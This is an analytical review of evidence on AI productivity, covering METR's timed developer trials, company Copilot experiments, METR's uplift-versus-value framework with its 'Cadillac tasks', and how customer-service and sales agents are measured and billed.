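Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

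One of the five factors was overconfidence. Developers could have stopped using AI if they noticed it was slowing them down, but people who expect a tool to help keep trying it. Another factor was how well the developers knew their projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, and several praised AI for unfamiliar work. One estimated that AI saved three hours the first time they used a feature of the version-control system Git.

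The other three causes limited what AI could do. Developers reported that it performed badly on large, complex projects and sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to use it before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of working time on tasks where AI was allowed. Finally, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it.

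Faulty timekeeping probably didn't cause the slowdown. On tasks with full recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the times developers reported. Unfinished tasks don't explain it either, since the developers who completed all their tasks were 21% slower.

Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a cause. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed just as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had had more than 100 hours, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speedup for the two developers to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative because it divides a small sample into much smaller ones. They also warn against applying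 the slowdown to new projects or to people working in unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

### The second trial and its missing work

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had come into wide use. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, time per task changed by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new recruits, and both intervals include zero.

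The new recruits' estimated gain was smaller, even though their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the first trial suggested AI should help more. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance. METR considers both estimates unreliable because much of the work most suited to AI never entered the trial.

Some developers declined to take part because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and this was more common than before. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who declined gain the most from AI, their absence makes the measured average gain too low.

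In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a reduction of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial shows no saving.

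A third loss came after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI is too low, and the gain from AI again looks too small. The opposite could happen if they dropped quick tasks out of boredom, but that seems less likely.

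METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI, so it probably made the first two problems worse. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

Timekeeping could bias the result in either direction. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. Counting the whole wait as time spent on the first task makes AI look slow. Leaving out the minutes spent checking on the agent makes it look fast. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. Extra tests take time, so comparing only hours would count an improvement as a delay.

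METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. That conclusion depends on the missing people and tasks having more to gain, and the first trial is a reason for caution, because its developers also had high expectations. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this with the second trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate. Expectations therefore somewhat predicted which tasks AI helped with, which supports METR's view of the bias. But the gain on those tasks was far smaller than a cut from 20 hours to two, although developers may not have submitted the most extreme cases.

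### Experiments that count finished work

Researchers who counted the tasks developers finished each week have reported larger gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. These are the field experiments that roughly agreed with the GitHub study's autocomplete result. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it offered only autocomplete.

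Many developers who were offered Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminders months later. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who used Copilot. If access raises a group's average output by 10% but only 40% of the group uses the tool, the gain per user is 25%.

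On this basis, users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%. Only Microsoft's was statistically significant by itself, and it has almost two thirds of the weight in the average. Accenture ran another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%.

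The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the Copilot users' work, but at Accenture the users' code compiled successfully in a smaller share of attempts. Microsoft's experiment also ended early because developers without Copilot began asking for it. METR had a more serious version of this problem three years later.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied full agents. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), 24 organisations that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than eight similar organisations that weren't using Cursor. Developers did not revert significantly more changes soon after merging them. However, the study did not assign the agent at random, and one unusual organisation among the eight in the comparison group could shift the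 result.

### How both kinds of result can be true

A change in time per task converts to a change in tasks per hour, because finishing a task in 18% less time means finishing 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22, times as many. The conversion is rough, but it puts the randomised studies on one scale:

| | Tools | Change in output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | early 2025 | −16% per hour | −28% to −2% |
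| METR's second trial, returning developers | from August 2025 | +22% per hour | −8% to +61% |
| METR's second trial, new developers | from August 2025 | +4% per hour | −8% to +18% |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2023 | +26% per week | +6% to +46% |

The gain in the company experiments is close to the estimate for METR's returning developers, and Sarkar's 39% also falls within that estimate's interval. The conflict is with the first trial, and better tools can't explain it because the company experiments used older tools than that trial did.

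The results differ partly because the trials studied different groups of developers. METR's first trial included only people who knew their code thoroughly, while the companies' developers ranged from new hires to managers. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among the less experienced developers.

The two measures also answer different questions, because a weekly count depends on how much time people spend coding as well as on how fast they work:

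*items finished per week = hours spent coding ÷ hours per item*

Suppose a developer codes for 10 hours a week and finishes five two-hour tasks. With AI, each task takes 19% longer, or 2.38 hours, but the work is less tiring, so the developer codes for 15 hours and finishes 6.3 tasks a week, 26% more than before. A timed trial of this developer would show METR's slowdown, while a count of pull requests would show the companies' increase. Whether the employer is better off depends on how the developer would otherwise have spent the five extra hours. An agent that works while its user does something else can have a similar effect, because more tasks get finished in the week even if none gets finished sooner.

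Activity counts also rise when each item contains less work. According to Plushcap's summary of Sarkar's study, lines and files per merged pull request stayed about the same, which is evidence against developers simply splitting the same work into more pull requests. But each pull request could still contain less work, because AI can use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take, though that difference could be due to chance.

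Developers also choose different work once they have AI, perhaps adding tasks they would never have done by hand. A fixed task list deliberately excludes this change. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a later study by Sarkar and Cursor that followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Their requests for simple work grew by 22% and their requests for complex work by 68%, with most of the growth in complex requests coming in the last six weeks. These are counts of messages to an AI tool, so they show what developers attempted but not how it turned out. They still make it less likely that the extra activity was all trivial work.

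### Late 2026: two models and one fixed task

METR considered several ways to repair its trials. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions might persuade people to work without AI. If each developer were assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing, they would hold back fewer tasks, but even more people would refuse, and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task removes the choice of tasks but makes the trial less realistic.

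In November 2026, METR reported on a pilot of that last design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work by hand.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The advantage is much clearer than in Hua's data on merged pull requests, where access to Fable 5 made little difference compared with Opus 4.8. This could be because a script can nearly always be made a little faster, so a stronger model can produce a better result, while a routine pull request is finished once it works. Hua's comparison also used a newer model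 than METR's, which used Opus 4.6.

The pilot covers a single task, and it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI. That would take a second factor:

*speed with Fable 5 relative to no AI = speed relative to Opus 4.6 × speed of Opus 4.6 relative to no AI*

The pilot measures only the first of the two. On the second, METR judged in February that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it had only very weak evidence of how much more. AI is therefore more likely to speed up experienced developers today than to slow them down, but these trials can't reliably show by how much. People's own estimates are higher, though they concern value instead of speed. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been in March 2025, when the timed developers were losing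 time, and twice as valuable in March 2026.

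## Speed against value: how cheap tasks inflate time savings

Any claim that AI makes someone twice as fast depends on which tasks are counted, and AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher who never made interactive charts because each took two days to program may make one every week once an agent can do it in an hour. The time saving looks small on the researcher's old work and large on the new work. In May 2026, METR published a method for relating both figures to the value of the work, which is what an employer wants to know.

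### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR calls the effect of AI on productivity "uplift" and measures it in three ways:

*uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks took without AI ÷ hours they would take with AI*

*uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI*

*uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI*

The old tasks are those that fill a typical day before AI is available, and the new tasks are those that fill a typical day once it is available, including any that people still do by hand.

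In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests, which take an hour each. Before AI, the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The tasks that filled an eight-hour day before AI would take six hours with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. The tasks that fill an eight-hour day with AI would take 12 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

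Uplift in value depends on what the work is worth. METR supposes that a day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, which favours a balanced mix. The old day is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, so the uplift in value is 41%.

### Why value lies between the two

The engineer's own choices explain why the uplift in value falls in the middle. With AI, the engineer can finish the old day's work with two hours to spare. Spending those hours on the same mix of work would bring the day's total to 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, worth a third more than before. The engineer chose to produce four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much. The uplift in value is therefore at least 33%.

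The upper limit comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of it, worth two thirds as much. The engineer preferred to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day was worth at least that much. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

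*uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks*

Economists have applied the same reasoning to the cost of living since the 1920s, because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper, much as the engineer switches to pull requests.

Where value lies within the range depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If documents and pull requests are useful only in pairs, the engineer does 5⅓ of each and all three measures equal 33%. If a pull request is always as good as a document, the engineer stops writing documents and finishes 16 pull requests. Value then doubles, although uplift on old tasks is still only 33%.

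The range widens when AI speeds up one task much more than the others. In METR's stronger case, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document still takes an hour:

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
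| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the stronger case, someone who measures only the new tasks would report that AI had tripled the engineer's productivity, although the value of the work had a little more than doubled.

### When the inequality fails

The argument assumes that a third more of every task is worth a third more in total. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value, and METR's economists replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones. In *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) replace this assumption with the assumption that an hour of free time always has the same value, and they measure the gain from AI in hours. The gain then lies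 between the hours AI saves on the old tasks and the hours it saves on the new ones.

A more doubtful assumption is that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each. Suppose the engineer's company ranks staff by pull requests, and the engineer responds by spending seven hours a day on them and one on documents. The engineer now produces 14 pull requests and one document a day, worth √14, or about 3.7, by METR's formula. These new tasks would have taken 15 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is +88%, but the value of the day has fallen by 6%. Uplift on old tasks is still +33%, so the change in value no longer falls between the two uplift figures.

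Honest mistakes can have the same effect. The developers in METR's first timed trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. People may also spend more time using AI than is worthwhile today because they want to learn to use it. METR accepts that such behaviour could reverse the inequalities.

The timed trials measured something between the two kinds of speed. Developers listed their tasks knowing they might or might not have AI for each one, so METR thinks the lists probably fell between what they would have chosen without AI and what they would have chosen with it. METR's later pilot gave everyone the same task, so it can't show how AI changes which tasks people choose.

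### Cadillac tasks

METR's economists call a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and the gain in value is much smaller than the time saved. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft that preceded METR's note, compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac, an American luxury car, cost the same as a Toyota. Buyers get a better car, but they gain less than the old price difference because they never thought the Cadillac was worth that much more.

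Cunningham makes the same point with a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold gains almost nothing, measured by what they bought before. Suppose they then spend 1% of their income on gold goods. Those goods would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so they seem twice as rich when measured by their new purchases, even though they have only replaced some steel and bronze with gold.

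*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, so the time saving was enormous. But the author had built almost none before, even after Cursor and Claude Opus 4 had reduced the work involved. Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the apps were worth little compared with the work they used to require.

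A person's past choices can put rough limits on a task's value. Suppose an app takes 200 hours to build by hand, 20 hours with last year's tools and one hour with today's. Someone who builds it only now must think it is worth more than one hour of their time but less than 20. Compared with building by hand, AI has saved them 199 hours, but their net gain is worth less than 19 hours of their time.

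A Cadillac task is busywork if its benefit doesn't justify the time and effort it still takes. The owner of a personal app does that remaining work and gets the benefit, so the app is probably a small but real gain. At work, other people often do some of the remaining work. An employee might spend an hour having an agent build a dashboard that four colleagues each take half an hour to check and someone else spends eight hours a year maintaining. The dashboard takes 11 hours of people's time in its first year, but its maker notices only one of them.

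Some tasks that nobody did before AI are very valuable. Suppose a program would save a laboratory's staff 500 hours of work, but writing it by hand would take 1,000. Before AI, the laboratory was right not to write it, but only because it wasn't worth 1,000 hours. If an agent cuts the writing time to ten hours, the laboratory gains 490 hours. That is about half the apparent time savings of 990 hours, but still a large benefit.

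There is a little direct evidence of how common such work is. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each session's successful results without AI. Time spent was measured by counting every ten-minute period in which a person typed a message. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

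The study treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. One employee reviewed eight of their own pull requests and said they would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 of them without AI. This work made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand, so almost half of the apparent saving was on work that would not otherwise have been done. Eight pull requests by one person are far too few for a general estimate, though Anthropic's staff reported that 27% of their own AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

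The ratios have other upward biases. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same sessions, and the sessions leave out the rest of the working day. If someone codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so their speedup for the whole day is 2.5 times. The employee with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. Running agents in parallel may have been a real advantage, or it may have made it easier to take on work of little value.

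Cunningham suggests testing how much people value these tasks by adding a small delay, such as five minutes of online puzzles before each one. If people abandon a task to avoid the delay, it can't have been worth much more to them than the time it took with AI, even if it would have taken hours by hand.

Cunningham and Whitfill also suggest that Cadillac tasks help explain why workers say they feel two to ten times as productive while national economies grow only modestly. Windfall Trust finds this more convincing than explanations based on measurement error or slow adoption. Neither source tests the idea, and delays in reviewing and releasing work, like those in the GitHub study, could produce the same pattern.

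### An estimate for the whole economy

The same problem affects estimates of what AI could add to national output. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory studied 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task and how long the user had spent on it with Claude's help. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

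Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a database of what people in each American occupation do. They weighted each task by its share of working time and of the country's wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. As METR restates the result, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages:

*gain in output ≈ share of work × ln(speedup) = 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177*

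METR puts this at roughly 17%. Anthropic's headline figure of 1.8% growth a year for ten years comes to about the same. Anthropic's figure assumes that the whole economy adopts AI over that period and that the models don't improve.

The logarithm comes from an assumption that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. Cunningham calculates how much this matters for a similar case, a fivefold speedup on 10% of someone's work:

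| How easily the faster work replaces other work | Gain if its share of time was 10% before AI | Gain if its share of time is 10% with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +8.7% | +40.0% |
| Just enough to keep its share constant | +17.5% | +17.5% |
| Easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2) | +40.0% | +8.7% |

The bottom row reverses the top one because what a 10% share in one period implies about the other depends on how easily people switch. If people switch easily and the faster work takes up 10% of their time with AI, it took up only about 2% before. In that case, most of what they now do quickly is work they had rarely thought worth doing.

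Tamkin and McCrory used the pre-AI mix of tasks, so by METR's inequality their estimate might be too low. But METR thinks it is probably too high, because a single O*NET task covers many different jobs. One such task is to prepare "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Claude may well write a memo from source material in a fifth of the usual time, but the estimate applies that speedup to every document the task covers.

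Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents, including one hour on memos that Claude could write five times as fast. With Claude, the same work would take 9.2 hours, an uplift of 9%. The worker then starts writing many more memos, spending three hours a week on them and seven on other documents. This new mix of tasks would have taken 22 hours by hand, so the uplift measured on it is 120%, while the uplift in value could be as low as 9%. Someone who saw only that documents still take ten hours a week, and that every conversation with Claude shows a fivefold speedup, would wrongly conclude that the worker had become five times as productive at documents.

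Windfall Trust finds METR's examples unconvincing, arguing that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish and that O*NET tasks are already narrow, so there may be little reason to divide them further. This argument is fair for translating a document but weaker for a category that ranges from invoices to financial statements. Data on how people divided their time within each task before they had AI would settle the question, but neither side has any. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for different degrees of substitution, but METR notes that they also applied a single speedup to each O*NET task.

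Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, noting that people probably use Claude where they expect it to help most, and that the conversations leave out any time people later spend checking or correcting the result. Claude's estimates of how long work takes are a smaller concern. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only each task's title and description.

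### A survey that asked about value

METR's survey, carried out between February and April 2026, tried to measure value directly. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR told them to count as valuable whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable" and put the question about value in three ways:

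- How many months would they have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If their team had to replace them with people just like them but without AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- What fraction of the value of their work would they have produced without AI?

Respondents' median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times. METR's theory predicts a higher figure for speed than for value if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind.

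METR had expected a larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI sped up nothing else, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), though the website may matter very little.

The answers were only moderately consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value without it, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR removed ten people whose answers contained many contradictions or impossibilities. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one such problem, most often that the shares of working time they gave for different activities added up to far too much.

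The sample is also unrepresentative. METR recruited people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it. About 70% of respondents were paid, with an average payment of $200.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their estimates may have been more accurate because they knew that developers in METR's trials had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR weakly favors this explanation, but its employees may instead have overcorrected, or their work may be less suited to AI.

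METR reviewed the seven people who had answered at least two of the value questions with a gain of ten times or more. It examined published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do did not seem realistic. One respondent appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the increase was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge. The review was informal and relied on the reviewers' own sense of what agents can do, but they did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for anyone.

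The survey is better evidence for comparisons than for the size of the gain. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. On one of the value questions, the median estimate rose between March 2025 and March 2026, and respondents forecast a further rise from 2 times to 2.5 times by March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar proportion each time, the upward trend could be real even though the level is wrong. But everyone estimated all three dates in one sitting, so the trend partly reflects a general belief that AI is improving. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

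METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said 29% of a month's salary for a month's access, which seems roughly in line with a large gain in value. But some offered more than their whole salary, and METR had only a language model's estimates of respondents' salaries. Because most of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer, METR suggests asking employers the same question. It also suggests making the choice real by taking some people's AI tools away for a month.

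## Agents that talk to customers and job applicants: conversations closed and results obtained

METR had to ask people in its survey what their work was worth because nobody had recorded it. When an agent talks to a customer or a job applicant, the company can often observe the result, such as whether the customer returns with the same problem or buys something, or whether the applicant starts the job. Each conversation also concerns one person, so the company can randomly assign some people to the agent and compare their results with everyone else's. Such a comparison is much harder for a change to a program, which usually reaches users together with many other changes.

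Companies still mostly publish counts of conversations. Besides closed tickets, they report the automation rate, or containment, which is the share of conversations that end without an employee taking part. Some vendors charge for each "resolution," which is supposed to mean a solved problem.

### How vendors count a resolution

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each "outcome" that its support agent Fin delivers. According to Fin's pricing page, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks". It is "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer is enough. A conversation therefore counts as resolved even if the customer gave up in frustration, as Intercom's FAQ acknowledges. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*,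 a promotional page by the company that handles Intercom's billing, describes a stricter rule, under which users pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

Intercom's terms include some protection. It doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects frustration and hands over the conversation, or if the customer goes silent after a question from Fin. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But if the customer phones instead, the charge would stand under these terms.

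Fin also sorts sales enquiries. Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as meeting the criteria and $0.99 for each one that it classifies as not meeting them. The company using Fin writes the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much when its own agent classifies a prospect as qualified.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter test for billing. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfied the customer's request. Conversations that pass count as "verified" resolutions and the rest as "contained" ones, and Zendesk bills only for the verified ones. They cost $1.50 each if bought in advance and $2.00 beyond the plan's allowance, according to eesel AI's *A practical guide to Zendesk automated resolutions in 2026*. The check catches plainly irrelevant answers, but a transcript can't show whether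 a promised refund arrived.

On 18 May 2026, Zendesk began to include contained resolutions in its headline rate, as Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains:

*old rate = verified ÷ all conversations*

*new rate = (verified + contained) ÷ all conversations*

If 500 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 150 are contained, counting both raises the rate from 50% to 65%, although the agent has not changed. Zendesk warned its customers to expect an increase and shows the two kinds separately. It argues that the old definitions missed much of what agents contribute, but the 150 extra conversations failed its own check.

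### A thousand chats

Suppose a company's agent handles those 1,000 chats and passes 350 of them to staff. The other 650 count as resolved, but 120 of these customers phone within a week about the same problem and 50 give up:

| What happened | Customers |
|---|---|
| Passed to staff | 350 |
| Counted as resolved, and the problem was solved | 480 |
| Counted as resolved, but the customer phoned later | 120 |
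| Counted as resolved, but the customer gave up | 50 |

The agent's resolution rate is 65%, but it solved only 48% of the problems. At $0.99 for each counted resolution, the company pays about $644 per 1,000 conversations, or $1.34 for each problem solved.

If a conversation with staff costs $6, the company seems to have saved $3,900 of staff time for $644, a gain of $3,256. The 120 phone calls cost $720 and reduce the gain to $2,536. If ten of the customers who gave up also leave the company, and each would have brought in $200 of profit, only $536 is left. The agent still pays for itself in this example, but the later calls and lost customers remove most of its apparent benefit. The example also overstates how well staff perform by assuming that they solve every problem at the first attempt.

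*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day experiment that randomly assigned customers to a new autonomous support agent or an older scripted bot. The analysis covered about 35,000 conversations. The automation rate was 80.8% with the new agent, compared with 63.3% with the older bot, and employees spent 30% less time per customer.

The share of customers who made contact again within two days fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and within five days from 42.7% to 39.8%. If the agent had raised its automation rate by brushing people off, more of them should have returned, so this is good evidence that the extra automation didn't come simply from turning customers away. However, the drop was 5.2 points at two days and only 2.9 at five, so some customers may just have come back later. The repeat contact rate also counts customers who gave up for good the same as those who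 got help.

### From conversations to jobs: Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant was handling two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". The announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, also gave figures closer to value. Customers were as satisfied as with human staff, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and an errand took less than two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million. According to Fortune (2024), the assistant's success seemed to have changed how the company hired.

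These were comparisons with an earlier period or with human staff, without random assignment. If the assistant got the easier questions, it would have looked faster and more accurate than a person even without being better.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, however, and still reported its success as the number of full-time agents whose work it did. By November 2025, Klarna put that number at 853 and the savings at $60 million.

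Commonwealth Bank of Australia used a count of calls to justify cutting jobs. In July 2025, the bank said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles, according to ITPro. The bot sorts incoming calls, and the bank argued that automating simple queries let customers get help more easily and quickly (Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025)).

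Members told the Finance Sector Union that calls were not falling, and the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded there that workloads had increased. Calls had risen and managers were arranging overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). In a statement on 21 August, quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the affected staff stay, move to another role or leave voluntarily (iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*).

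Calls might have risen even more without the bot, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. But the job cuts were doubtful even on the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week. Spread over 45 people, that is about 44 calls each, or nine a working day, which would not fill a full-time job unless the calls were very long. Klarna's figures imply about 150 conversations a day for each of its 700 agents. Chats are shorter than calls, and staff can hold several at once, but the gap is large enough to show that the number of conversations is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

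### An assistant for support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in customer service. It followed 5,172 support workers as their company introduced an AI tool to different people at different times. The tool suggested replies, and the workers decided what to send. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

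The economists also found that customers wrote more politely to staff who had the tool and asked for a manager less often, and that newer workers were less likely to quit. Lower turnover saves money in an industry that constantly has to train replacements, and a count of resolved issues would not include that saving. The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about current models. Because the tool assisted staff, the figure is no evidence about an agent that answers customers alone.

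### Sales with and without an agent

Sales are a more direct measure of value than resolutions because customers have to spend their own money. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments at a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. In the most successful, which covered 44,614 people over two months, a chatbot acting alone answered questions from shoppers who had not yet bought anything. Those with the chatbot spent 16.3% more than those without it (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 28%), or about 27 cents more each. More of them bought something, but the average size of a purchase did not change significantly.

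Shoppers without the chatbot got an automatic message that no help was available, which was the platform's normal practice. The 16.3% is therefore a fair estimate of what the chatbot added there, but a shop with human staff should expect a different result. In further experiments, the chatbot alone performed about as well as human staff, so for a company that already answers shoppers' questions, the main benefit of using the chatbot alone would be lower costs. Shoppers who had the chatbot and could also reach a person spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, although that result was significant only at the 10% level.

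Higher sales could also mean that the chatbot talked people into buying things they didn't want. To check this, Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and compared customers' ratings. Returns did not rise significantly, and ratings improved slightly. These results are reassuring, but some dissatisfied customers never return a product. Two of the researchers had worked as consultants for the platform, and a third was its employee.

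In another of the experiments, output grew far more than sales. Human staff had written about 2,000 different marketing messages for customers' phones, while AI produced nearly 2.7 million. Sales in the group assigned to AI messages were 1.6% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of people who bought something rose by a statistically significant 3%, but from a base of only 0.16%. Only about 40% of the group received AI messages, which may have diluted the effect.

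A newer and much larger trial, reported in Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), tested an autonomous sales agent called Javo. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (interval +5.1% to +14.9%), and returns and complaints did not increase. On 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought or enquired seriously, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

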